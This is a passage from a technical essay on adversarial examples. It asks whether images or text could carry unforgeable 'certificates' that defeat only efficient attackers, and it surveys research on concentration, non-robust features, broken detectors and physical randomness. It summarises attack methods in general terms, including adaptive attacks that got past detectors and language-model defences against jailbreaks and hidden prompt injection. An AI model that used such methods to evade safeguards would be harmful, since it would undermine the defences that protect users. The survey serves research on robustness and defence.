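More generally, an attacker can transfer the attack from one distribution to another with two efficient maps, one in each direction. The maps must turn typical inputs into typical inputs and roughly undo each other, and the map to the second distribution must not stretch distances much. An image generator that turns independent Gaussian numbers into pictures could provide this map. The attacker would also need an efficient way to recover suitable numbers from a given picture, which would be impossible for most pictures if the generator were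 a one-way function.

The choice of distance also affects how much the theorem rules out. For Gaussian data, Etesami and colleagues get a bound of the same order, √(n · ln(1/(εδ))), when the distance is the sum of the absolute changes. Their result for Euclidean distance is weaker. If each coordinate has variance 1, an unbounded attacker can raise a classifier's error rate from 1 to 99 percent with changes of length at most about 4.65, however many coordinates there are. The efficient attack needs changes of length up to about n^(1/4) times a power of log n. For n = 10,000, n^(1/4) alone is 10, while a typical input has length 100. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a classifier could be robust only against efficient attackers for change sizes between these two bounds, but it is not evidence that such a classifier exists.

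### How concentrated are real images?

Because photographs don't follow a product distribution, researchers have tried to measure their concentration directly. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, looked for a region that contains at least a share α of the data and that an attacker can reach from as few other pictures as possible. A classifier that was wrong only on the best such region would be as robust against attackers with unlimited computing power as any classifier with an error rate of α can be.

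Nobody can check every possible error region, so researchers searched among simple shapes. For attackers who may slightly change every colour value in a picture, they sorted the densest parts of the data into clusters, enclosed each cluster in a high-dimensional box, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They fitted the boxes to training pictures, then counted how many test pictures lay in the error region or close enough for the attacker to move them into it.

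Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that contained 5.9 percent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. When every colour value could shift by up to 8/255 of its full range, 18.1 percent of the pictures were either in the region already or could be moved into it. In a strongly concentrated distribution, almost all of them would have been. They also built regions with about the same error rates as published networks trained to withstand attacks, including regions for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

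| Data and permitted change | Constructed region: pictures inside, and within reach | Trained network: errors without attack, and under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 1.35%, 8.28% | 1.20%, 10.70% |
| MNIST, Euclidean length 1.5 | 1.08%, 2.12% | 1.00%, 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 14.22%, 29.21% | 12.70%, 52.96% |

For pixel shifts on MNIST, the network was close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10, it misclassified 53 percent of pictures under attack, compared with 29 percent for the constructed region, so concentration alone cannot explain why that network was so vulnerable.

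The 29 percent is for a hypothetical classifier facing unbounded attackers, while the 53 percent comes from attacks that people ran on a real network. The difference between them is therefore not the gap between efficient and unbounded attackers. Computational limits evidently did not protect the network on those pictures.

Finding these regions also doesn't show how to train a better network. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that finding a classifier with such errors might be much harder than finding the region, or even infeasible. The estimates are also uncertain, because they approach the true limit only as the numbers of boxes and pictures grow together, and real collections are finite. In a test with 75 boxes and shifts of up to 16/255, 19.8 percent of the training pictures were within reach, compared with 28.8 percent of the test pictures.

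**Estimates from image generators.** Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, avoided the shortage of pictures by studying generated ones. They assumed that a separate generator produces each class from a list of Gaussian numbers. The distribution of these lists is concentrated, so if small changes to a list cause only small changes to the picture, the distribution of pictures is somewhat concentrated too.

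Let L be the most that a generator stretches small distances, and suppose the classifier has an error rate of α on every class. If the attacker may make changes of Euclidean length b, its success rate is at least:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + b/L) − δ

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and δ is the probability that a generator stretches distances by more than L. If α is 5 percent, b equals L, and δ is negligible, then an unbounded attacker succeeds on at least 26 percent of pictures. A generator that stretches distances more gives a weaker limit.

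Zhang and colleagues trained generators on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then tested robust training methods on the generated pictures, so that they could compare the trained networks with the theoretical limit for the same distribution. The networks were far less robust than that limit. The result depends on how well the generators imitate real pictures, but it agrees with the estimates made from real data.

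In 2021, Jack Prescott, Xiao Zhang and David Evans replaced the 2019 method's boxes with half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary. For standard Gaussian data, half-spaces are the regions of a given probability with the fewest other points within reach. On image collections, they gave more robust error regions than the boxes had, which further widened the gap in robustness between such regions and trained networks.

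None of these estimates account for what the pictures show. One tenth of the pictures in CIFAR-10 are of frogs, so a classifier that mislabels every frog and nothing else has an error rate of 10 percent. If no permitted change can turn another picture into a frog, even a computationally unbounded attacker can't cause errors on the other 90 percent. Such a classifier is very robust for its error rate, although nobody would train one.

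Zhang and Evans addressed this problem in other work from 2021. Using many people's labels for the same CIFAR-10 pictures, they found that trained networks tend to make mistakes where people disagree. They then searched only for error regions with similar disagreement. This condition can only raise the estimated risk under attack, so it brings the limit closer to what trained networks achieve.

Networks have also improved since these studies. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a network that correctly classified about 94 percent of untouched CIFAR-10 pictures and about 74 percent under strong attacks with shifts of up to 8/255. Its error rate under attack was about 26 percent, half that of the network in the 2019 comparison. The 2019 region with a similar error rate on untouched pictures had 18 percent of pictures within reach, so even by that estimate, networks could still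 improve somewhat.

If image classifiers can get close to these limits, they will be robust against unbounded attackers on most pictures, and no hidden hardness would be needed to explain or achieve that robustness. Photographs might still contain something like a signature, but the measurements remove one reason to hope so, which was that concentration seemed to make every other kind of robustness impossible.

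### Tasks with simple labelling rules

Another result applies to any distribution of inputs, but depends on how complicated the correct labels are. It uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of labelling rules shatters a set of inputs if its rules can produce every assignment of two labels to them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

For example, the rules that label a number 1 if it lies above some threshold and 0 otherwise have VC dimension 1. They can give a single number either label, but none of them labels the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. Rules that split a circle in half with a line through its centre have VC dimension 2.

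*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, the source of the theorem on watermarks, defences and transferable attacks, also shows that a defence in that theorem's sense exists if the correct labelling rule belongs to a class of VC dimension d. This defence works against attackers of any size, and its own size is polynomial in d/ε, where ε is the allowed error rate. As before, the defender may flag a batch of inputs as suspicious.

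The threshold rules show why unlimited computation doesn't help the attacker. Suppose the training examples show that the label changes somewhere between 0.49 and 0.51. Every threshold rule that fits the examples gives the same labels outside this interval, so the attacker can cause errors only with inputs inside it. With enough training examples, natural inputs rarely fall inside the interval, so a batch with many inputs there looks suspicious.

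The result is hard to apply to photographs because nobody knows a simple class that contains the correct labelling rule. Neural networks can fit even random labels on the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, which suggests that their VC dimension is at least about 50,000. A defence based on a class this large would need far more examples than CIFAR-10 contains.

A low VC dimension also doesn't rule out certificates in the inputs. A designer could sign examples whose labels follow a simple threshold rule, and a classifier that checked the signatures might still be robust only against efficient attackers. But the defender would have another way to detect attacks, one that works regardless of the attacker's computing power.

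## What hidden structure do real images and text contain, and who can exploit it?

Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict what the pictures show. Neural networks rely on these patterns, and small changes to a picture can reverse them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call them non-robust features and argue that they cause much of image classifiers' vulnerability. Ordinary data therefore do have hidden structure that affects robustness, but this structure helps the attacker.

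### Features that predict the label and are easy to reverse

In their definition, a feature is any function f that assigns a number to each input, scaled to have average 0 and variance 1 over the data. Take a task with the two labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, which means that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is also robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every input:

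average over (x, y) of [ minimum over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

If this average is negative, the feature is useful but non-robust.

For example, suppose one class of CIFAR-10-sized pictures has a fixed pattern that raises or lowers each of the 3,072 colour values by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other class has the reverse pattern. Random noise of about 0.1 per value hides both patterns from a viewer. A classifier can match the sign of each value to the pattern and then average them all, which reduces the noise to about 0.002 and separates the classes almost perfectly. But an attacker can turn one pattern into the other by shifting every value by 0.02.

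Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real pictures contain enough non-robust features to learn from:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They picked a target class for each training picture and changed the picture slightly, so that the network assigned it to that class.
3. They replaced the picture's label with the target class. To a person, the pictures looked unchanged and nearly all the labels looked wrong.
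4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

They did the same with part of ImageNet. The new networks classified many normal pictures correctly:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
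| Altered pictures, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With fixed targets, all pictures of one class get the same new label. For example, every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned only the visible shapes would then call every dog in the test a cat. The new network still classified 43.7 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing, so it must have learned something from the small changes.

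Other researchers disagreed about what the network trained by Ilyas and colleagues had learned. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features had leaked into the changes and could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy with random targets. Leakage is a weaker explanation for fixed targets, where each picture's own shapes point to the wrong class. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered pictures whose labels were all wrong, and that network also learned to classify normal pictures. Wallace sees the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a case of learning from another network's errors.

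Non-robust features also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, because networks that learn from similar data pick up similar patterns. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that this transfer would be hard to explain if adversarial examples exploited accidental quirks of a single network. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such patterns also occur in medical data. They can cause errors without an attacker, too. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified pictures on which they mislead ordinary networks, while networks trained for robustness do better.

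People may perceive some of this structure. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of them.

Non-robust features are nearly the reverse of a certificate, because people can barely see them but an efficient attacker can easily rewrite them. Ilyas and colleagues rewrote them in a whole training set. A classifier that relies on them has adversarial examples near almost every input, and attackers find these easily, so the risk is high against both efficient and unbounded attackers, with no gap between the two.

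### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with patterns in the data. Nakkiran searched for image changes that fooled one CIFAR-10 network but not ten similar ones. With shifts of up to 8/255 per colour value, the search succeeded on 98.6 percent of images. Only 0.8 percent of these changes had the intended effect on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1 percent for a standard attack.

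Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these examples. The new network correctly classified only 2.5 percent of normal test pictures, compared with 23.7 percent when the examples came from the standard attack. It had learned the visible shapes with their wrong labels.

A network can also be vulnerable when the data contain no fragile patterns. In another of Nakkiran's tests, the pictures were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10 percent were mislabelled. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear rule withstands shifts of 0.9 per pixel. A neural network that fit nearly all 10,000 training pictures, including the mislabelled ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after shifts of 0.01. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data, before it memorised the wrong labels.

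Nakkiran also considers the definition of non-robust features empty, because for any robust feature, one can define a function that agrees with it on the data but changes sharply right next to the data points, and this function counts as a non-robust feature. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never claimed non-robust features were the only cause of adversarial examples. As long as these features are one cause, fixing the bugs won't make a network robust.

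Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common the two kinds are. They checked whether each successful adversarial example also changed the outputs of four networks trained in the same way from different starting points. With shifts of up to 3/255 on CIFAR-10, about 40 percent of the examples barely affected the other networks, which suggests bugs. At 8/255, only 0.2 percent did. Attacks with small shifts thus often exploit bugs, while those with larger shifts mostly reverse features that all the networks share. The bugs were also fragile, since random cropping, rotation and similar changes restored the correct label for about 86 percent of these pictures.

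### Overlapping features inside the network

Two recent papers look for the cause in superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions that stand for different features then have to overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, the network reads feature j as:

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i

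On normal inputs, most features are inactive and the sum is small, but an attacker can slightly activate many of them at once. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.05, the target appears to rise by 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied superposition in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. They found indirect signs of the same reduction in a standard image network, but could not change its superposition directly to test the effect on robustness. They suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples.

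Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, claim that such interference is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. In their small networks, the best attack they calculated from the weights closely matched the attacks found by search (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When they gave a network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Attacks transferred to other networks in 98 percent of cases when correlations in the data forced all networks to arrange their features the same way, but in only 5 percent when the data did not constrain the arrangement.

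Superposition is compatible with both earlier accounts, because the overlaps depend partly on the data and partly on the network. Under all three explanations, attackers can find attacks with little computation, by reversing shared features, searching for one network's quirks, or reading the overlaps from the network's weights.

### Natural regularities as certificates

Besides the watermarks and signatures that people add on purpose, real data contain regularities that an attack might disturb. Such a regularity could produce a gap only if it met the five conditions on a certificate. The table below applies those conditions to four candidates.

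Light follows publicly known rules. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) advises people to look for inconsistent shadow directions, impossible reflections and perspective errors. But these rules constrain only the large shapes in a scene. An attacker who shifts every colour value by 8/255 changes the classifier's answer without moving any shadows, so the lighting stays consistent. Replacing an object would require a new shadow, which graphics software can compute, but the replacement usually changes more pixels than any attacker is allowed to change.

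A classifier that seems to check lighting may also rely on other cues. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) presents test pictures with wrong or missing shadows and reflections, and warns that a model could recognise them by traces of editing, such as the outline of a transferred shadow, without checking the physics.

**Sensor noise.** The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, which leaves a faint pattern in every photograph the camera takes. Forensic examiners estimate this pattern from several photographs and test whether a questioned picture contains it. The pattern identifies the camera but carries no information about what the picture shows. An attacker who slightly changes the pixels of a genuine photograph keeps most of the pattern and so does not need to forge it.

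A forger can also copy the pattern. Geradts (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, tested a known forgery that makes a picture appear to come from a camera whose photographs are public. In 100 simulated cases, every forgery reached the threshold for a match, and the typical change was only about 0.1 percent of the brightness range. A second test looks for traces of the photographs that the forger copied from. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent pictures, it caught every forgery, but the examiner needs those source photographs. Generative models weaken the traces, and Geradts considers detecting their forgeries an open problem.

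**Agreement between image regions.** Objects in a photograph tend to belong together. For example, a stop sign fits at an intersection, but a speed limit sign there is suspicious. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to learn which objects occur together and flag violations. Against attacks not designed to evade the detector, it mostly scored above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

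In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), a group that included some of the same researchers, then tested attackers who took the detector into account. In most cases, these attackers fooled the object recogniser more than 85 percent of the time and evaded the context check more than 80 percent of the time. The context comes from the same picture, through the same kind of network, so small changes to the picture can corrupt it too. In Construction 7, the error-correcting code keeps the key readable despite such changes.

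Changing "dogs" to "dog" in "the dogs bark" breaks the agreement between noun and verb, which anyone who knows English can check. But the attacker can fix the verb by changing one more word, or keep "dogs" and replace "bark" with "sleep", which already agrees with it. Language models quickly produce fluent alternatives to almost any sentence. Changing one word in a long document can also contradict a later passage, but a reader who spots the contradiction knows what else the attacker would have to change.

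| Condition | Lighting | Sensor noise | Image regions | Grammar and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier can check it without a secret | Yes | Yes, with other photographs from the camera | Yes | Yes |
| Bound to the content | Only to large shapes | No | Only to the mix of objects | Partly |
| Efficient attackers cannot forge it | No | No | No | No |
| Unbounded attackers can replace it within the budget | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Often |
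| Remains readable after small changes | Usually | Yes, because the reference pattern is stored elsewhere | No | Usually |

None of the four candidates is hard to forge, and the reasons are similar. Someone who knows the rules of shadows or grammar can both check whether something fits them and make something that fits, whereas a signature is easy to check but hard to forge. Detectors for natural regularities also tend to give a score that improves gradually as the input becomes more consistent, so an attacker can see which changes help, which a forger of signatures cannot.

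### The record of detectors and other defences

The oldest systematic test of what happens when attackers adapt is *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Its results are still representative. Some methods failed even against attackers who did not know which defence they faced. The properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples from natural pictures were not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

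*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces the later history. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven worked by obscuring the gradient, which attackers normally use to guide their search, and the researchers circumvented all seven. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences.

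The seven defences of 2018 were perhaps the closest thing in practice to computational robustness. They left the adversarial examples in place and made them harder to find by the usual method. But hiding one source of guidance from attackers doesn't make the search hard if they can use others, and no proof linked these defences to any problem researchers believed to be hard.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective. Breaking a single defence no longer counts as a research contribution, so papers usually break many at once.

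*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a new detector and tests it against attacks that target the detector's own score, which many earlier papers failed to do. In November 2026, *Learning to Verify* still warned that detectors can look effective against fixed attacks and fail once attackers include the detector in their search. *Laundering AI Authority* judges that no current defence is scalable, provable and robust in practice. It accepts that adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, has withstood adaptive attacks, although it scales poorly to large models and protects only against the kinds of change used in training.

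Filters for suspicious text fail in the same way as detectors for images. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one evaluation in which attacks got past 12 defences for language models and another in which they got past all eight defences tested. These defences are meant to stop users from persuading a model to break its rules, or to stop the model from following instructions hidden in web pages and documents. Neither evaluation tested grammar as a certificate.

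### Why detection is not an easy way out

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why so many claims about detectors were implausible. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly labels an original picture x, and never accepts a wrong label within distance ε of it. The following classifier, which never refuses, then withstands every change of up to ε/2:

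1. Run the detector on the received picture. If it accepts, output its label.
2. If it refuses, search every picture within ε/2 of the received one until the detector accepts something, and output that label.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of the received picture. Whatever it finds is within ε of x, where the detector accepts only the right label. The search may take exponential time, but the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did.

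Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly handled 75 percent of pictures correctly under changes of Euclidean length up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75 percent accuracy under changes of length up to 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30 percent. Tramèr concludes that such a detector is either an unnoticed breakthrough or, more probably, less robust than its designers believed.

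A third possibility is computational robustness, where a detector could resist efficient attackers without implying a better classifier. The proof assumes that no wrongly accepted picture exists within ε, but in Construction 7 such inputs do exist, with forged signatures. Efficient attackers can't find them, but the exhaustive search in step 2 might. Tramèr says that the reduction does not cover the cryptographic tasks, but cites Garg and colleagues only for hardness that affects the learner. Many of the published detectors were not even computationally robust, because efficient attackers later found their errors.

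### What follows from successful attacks

When an efficient attack succeeds on nearly every input, an unbounded attacker can do little better. Crawford and colleagues ran such an attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, using shifts of up to 8/255, and the network's accuracy fell from 94.1 to 0.7 percent. An unbounded attacker could therefore lower accuracy by at most another 0.7 percentage points.

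The same attack left an adversarially trained network with 61.6 percent accuracy. The gap at 8/255 could therefore be anywhere from zero to 61.6 points, depending on how many of the pictures the network still classified correctly have adversarial examples that no efficient attacker can find. With shifts of up to 32/255, accuracy fell to 1.4 percent, so the gap is at most 1.4 points, which is again too small to matter. Attacks place weaker limits on the gap as networks become more robust, but this is not evidence that a gap exists.

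Successful attacks on current classifiers also don't show that every classifier must fail. In Construction 7, someone who tested only the bare classifier could wrongly conclude that the task offers no protection, even though the classifier that checks signatures resists attack. If photographs contained an unforgeable pattern that no current network checks, attacks on these networks would succeed just as they do now.

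One can reasonably reply that repeated failure is still evidence. Suppose one in ten proposed defences rested on something that efficient attackers could not overcome. If the defences were independent, the chance of thirty in a row failing would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. Carlini and colleagues also write that researchers generally consider these defences much easier to break than traditional security systems. A defence that happened to rest on real cryptographic hardness should have taken longer to break.

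But the thirty defences are far from independent. Most of them retrain a network, add a detector to it or clean its input, and attackers often reuse the same ideas against all of them. The list also includes only defences that someone broke, so it can't give the failure rate among all proposals. The record is strong evidence against these familiar kinds of defence, but much weaker evidence about unforgeable patterns in photographs, because hardly any of the designers were looking for one.

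## Could physical or biological processes produce something unforgeable?

A natural certificate would have to come from the process that produced the data, such as light scattering off a scene or an animal growing its markings. Physicists and learning theorists have given reasons to expect that such processes leave mostly simple patterns. These reasons are weaker than they look, because even simple processes can be very hard to run backwards.

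### Why physical data are often simple to model

A picture with a million pixels in 256 shades of grey has 256 to the power of a million possible versions. A table with the probability that each version shows a cat would have far more entries than the universe has atoms, yet networks with a few million parameters recognise cats well. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, attribute this partly to physics. They start from a measure of how improbable an input x is, given that it belongs to class y:

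H(x) = −ln p(x | y)

Physicists call this quantity the Hamiltonian, H, and it corresponds to energy. One can write H as a sum of terms, each of which multiplies some of the input's values together and scales the product by a coefficient. A general H needs an astronomical number of terms, but the Hamiltonians in physics rarely multiply more than four values together. Things also directly affect only their immediate surroundings, which removes most of the remaining terms. The same law usually applies everywhere, so the same coefficients recur.

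Suppose a microphone records 1,000 successive air pressures. If no term multiplies more than two of them, H has 501,501 coefficients. If only successive readings interact, about 2,000 remain. If the law also stays the same over time, 3 are enough. Lin and colleagues add that complicated pictures can come from a short chain of simple steps. For example, the 32 parameters of the standard model of particle physics determine the distribution of all megapixel pictures of galaxies.

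They also say the argument can fail when someone takes data with a simple Hamiltonian and discards some of the variables, or observes only complicated functions of them, because the result is usually no longer simple. A camera does both, since it flattens a scene and records nothing behind the visible surfaces. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that low polynomial order is irrelevant to the main question, which is how networks find functions that recognise large objects such as dogs from the values of individual pixels.

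A more serious problem for certificates is that counting parameters shows only that a process is easy to describe, and cryptographic functions are easy to describe too. A pseudorandom generator needs only a short program and a 128-bit seed, so it passes the same test as the galaxies. Lin and colleagues prove that an observer can undo a chain of generating steps one at a time without losing any further information about the class, but their proof shows only that suitable functions exist, not that anyone can compute them efficiently.

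Low order and locality don't guarantee easy computation either. Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that it is NP-hard to find the lowest-energy state of certain grids of magnetic atoms, even though each term of the Hamiltonian involves at most two neighbouring atoms. Interaction strengths vary across these grids, so the grids lack the symmetry of the microphone example.

### Small patches already predict the label

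Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *The Implications of Local Correlation on Learning Some Deep Functions*, give a more direct argument from tests on real pictures. They point out that hardness proofs for learning neural networks all show that no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than guessing, whereas doing slightly better is easy on photographs. They trained a linear classifier on a single 3-by-3-pixel patch, less than 1 percent of a CIFAR-10 picture. It classified 18.0 to 21.3 percent of the test pictures correctly, depending on the patch's position, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it reached 0.25 to 0.46 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing.

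They contrast this with parity, where the label depends on whether the number of −1s among k unknown positions is even or odd. If every value is equally likely to be 1 or −1, no position on its own predicts the label better than chance. If each value is 1 with probability 0.6, every relevant position predicts the label very slightly better than a constant guess does. For k = 5, a relevant position is right 50.08 percent of the time, compared with 50.02 percent for the constant guess. In an experiment with 5 relevant positions out of 128, a small network failed completely on the balanced data but learned the biased data perfectly.

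Malach and Shalev-Shwartz call this property local correlation. They prove that, for a family of tree-shaped circuits, training a network layer by layer finds the right function in polynomial time if the property holds at every stage of the computation that determines the label. They also found that, in a network trained on ImageNet photographs, features from each layer they tested predict the label better than chance.

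This is good evidence against one kind of hardness for the learner, but it doesn't show whether the data contain a certificate. If someone signed every picture in CIFAR-10 as in Construction 7, the pictures would remain readable, and a 3-by-3 patch would predict the label exactly as well as before. Local correlation may still help explain why ordinary classifiers are easy to attack. If evidence for a label builds up patch by patch, an attacker can remove it one patch at a time and see the progress.

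### A passive opponent and an active one

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave a reason to expect that scientists can decode nature. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he imagines two devils. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who bluffs, hides its methods and changes them once the scientist begins to understand them. The Augustinian devil is only a measure of the scientist's own ignorance, and it stays defeated once understood. Wiener holds that nature is like the Augustinian devil because it offers "resistance to decoding" but does not invent new ways to jam communication.

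A certificate doesn't need an active opponent, though. A signature scheme is passive, because its rules are public and stay fixed while attackers study them. But cryptographers select those rules by keeping the designs that nobody manages to break and discarding the rest, and nothing comparable selects physical laws for making forgery hard. Wiener's contrast therefore makes natural certificates less likely but doesn't rule them out.

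Living things do have active opponents. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African songbird, lays eggs whose colours and markings differ from one female to the next, and the cuckoo finch lays imitations in its nests. Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens reported in 2010 that prinias use several of these visual differences to recognise and reject foreign eggs. Biologists call such markings signatures. But a marking identifies the mother and does not depend on any other content, so it fails the second condition on a certificate. The finch also finds it hard to copy only because it can't choose what its eggs look like, whereas anyone with a paintbrush could copy the marking.

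### Local rules can be hard to reverse

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each according to its own value and those of a few cells nearby. Scientists use such grids to model physical systems in which influences spread at a limited speed. In *Cryptography by Cellular Automata or How Fast Can Complexity Emerge in Nature?*, Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz (2010) asked how many steps an automaton must run before nobody can efficiently work out its earlier state from its current one.

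A consistent past is always easy to find on a line of cells, but on a two-dimensional grid, a single step can make finding one infeasible for almost all starting states. The proof assumes the hardness of decoding random linear codes, a problem closely related to noisy parity. Under the same assumption, the values from a single step, together with some of the starting values, can form a pseudorandom sequence, so locality alone doesn't prevent cryptographic hardness.

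The geometry still helps an attacker. An algorithm can reverse one step on a grid of n cells in time about 2^√n, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, this is roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is still infeasible. But a polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximate past, one that leads to the observed state in all but a small share of cells. Oded Goldreich notes that the result by Applebaum and colleagues contradicts the feeling that cryptographic hardness goes together with problems that are hard even to approximate.

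A signature check works on exact bits, but a check on a natural mark has to tolerate measurement noise, so a forger may need only an approximate solution. If the check accepts states that match in 99 percent of cells, the approximate method already produces states that pass.

Applebaum and colleagues also report that a cellular automaton can't sign messages or verify signatures in any fixed number of steps. Many natural processes run much longer, and some automata can simulate any computer if they run long enough. But the hard automata in the proof are elaborate designs whose update rules may differ from cell to cell so that the grid encodes a problem from coding theory. They show what local rules can do, but provide little evidence about the rules that nature uses.

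### Chaotic dynamics

Chaotic systems seem to offer something like a natural one-way function, because they follow simple laws but soon become unpredictable. A standard example is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). A small error in the starting value doubles on average at each step, so someone who knows that value to ten decimal places can no longer forecast x at all after about 33 steps.

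Going backwards is easy, however. The value before y was one of these two:

x = (1 ± √(1 − y))/2

If the map has just produced 0.36, the previous value was 0.1 or 0.9. After n steps there are 2ⁿ possible starting values, but a forger needs only one of them and can find it by picking either sign each time. Errors also shrink on average in this direction. This defeats an obvious kind of certificate, a record of successive states that anyone can check against the law:

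| | First value | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine record | 0.792 | 0.658 | 0.900 | 0.360 |
| Forged record | 0.788 | 0.668 | 0.887 | 0.400 |

The forger wanted the last value to be 0.400 and computed the others backwards. Up to rounding, both records obey the law at every step, and the changes to the earlier values are smaller than the change to the last one. The example shows that chaos alone isn't enough to prevent forgery. However, real systems such as flowing water have many variables, and some errors grow when one computes backwards, so forging a video of a river this way could be much harder.

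In *Correspondences in Computational and Dynamical Complexity I*, Everett (2026) studies when chaotic systems contain hard problems. In these problems, each string of n bits picks a starting point, and the question is whether any of these points lands in a given target region after n steps. Everett proves that if every algorithm for such a problem takes exponential time, the system has positive topological entropy, meaning that its number of distinguishable trajectories grows exponentially with time. The logistic map has positive topological entropy, since its number of distinguishable trajectories doubles at each step.

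The theorem shows that hardness implies chaos, but a natural certificate would require chaos to imply hardness. Everett calls a system pseudorandom if one of its problems has no polynomial-time algorithm. No one knows whether such systems exist, and a proof that one does would also prove that P ≠ NP. Even that proof would establish only worst-case hardness. Everett conjectures that certain systems with hard problems also have problems that are hard on average, and describes this as a precursor to building one-way functions from them.

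A simpler reason that a photograph doesn't contain a chaotic certificate is that it records only one moment, so a checker wouldn't have the starting state it needs. Chaos makes it hard to predict what the clouds will look like on a given afternoon, but nobody can tell from the picture that they should have looked different.

### Disordered materials

Some objects are much harder to copy than to make. Ravinkanth's MIT thesis describes hash functions, which condense a large input into a short string, that use three-dimensional physical structures. The first of these structures were blocks of clear epoxy, 10 by 10 by 2.5 millimetres, with about a cent's worth of tiny glass spheres scattered inside. Laser light bounces off many spheres as it passes through a block and comes out as a speckled pattern. A camera records the pattern, and a program turns it into a 2,400-bit key.

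Lighting four tokens from 144 angles each produced 576 keys. Two different keys differed in half their bits on average, while two readings of the same key differed in a quarter, because nobody can put a token back in exactly the same position. A reader can therefore accept a token if at most 984 bits, or 41 percent, are wrong. Drilling a hole half a millimetre wide and a millimetre deep changed 46 percent of the bits, so the damaged token would fail this test.

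To check a token, the issuer first measures how it responds to several randomly chosen beams and stores the results privately. Later, a distant terminal has to supply the right response to one of these beams, and the issuer never uses that beam again. The stored list has to stay secret because anyone who obtained it could answer without the token. This scheme therefore fails the first condition on a certificate, which is that checking it needs no secret.

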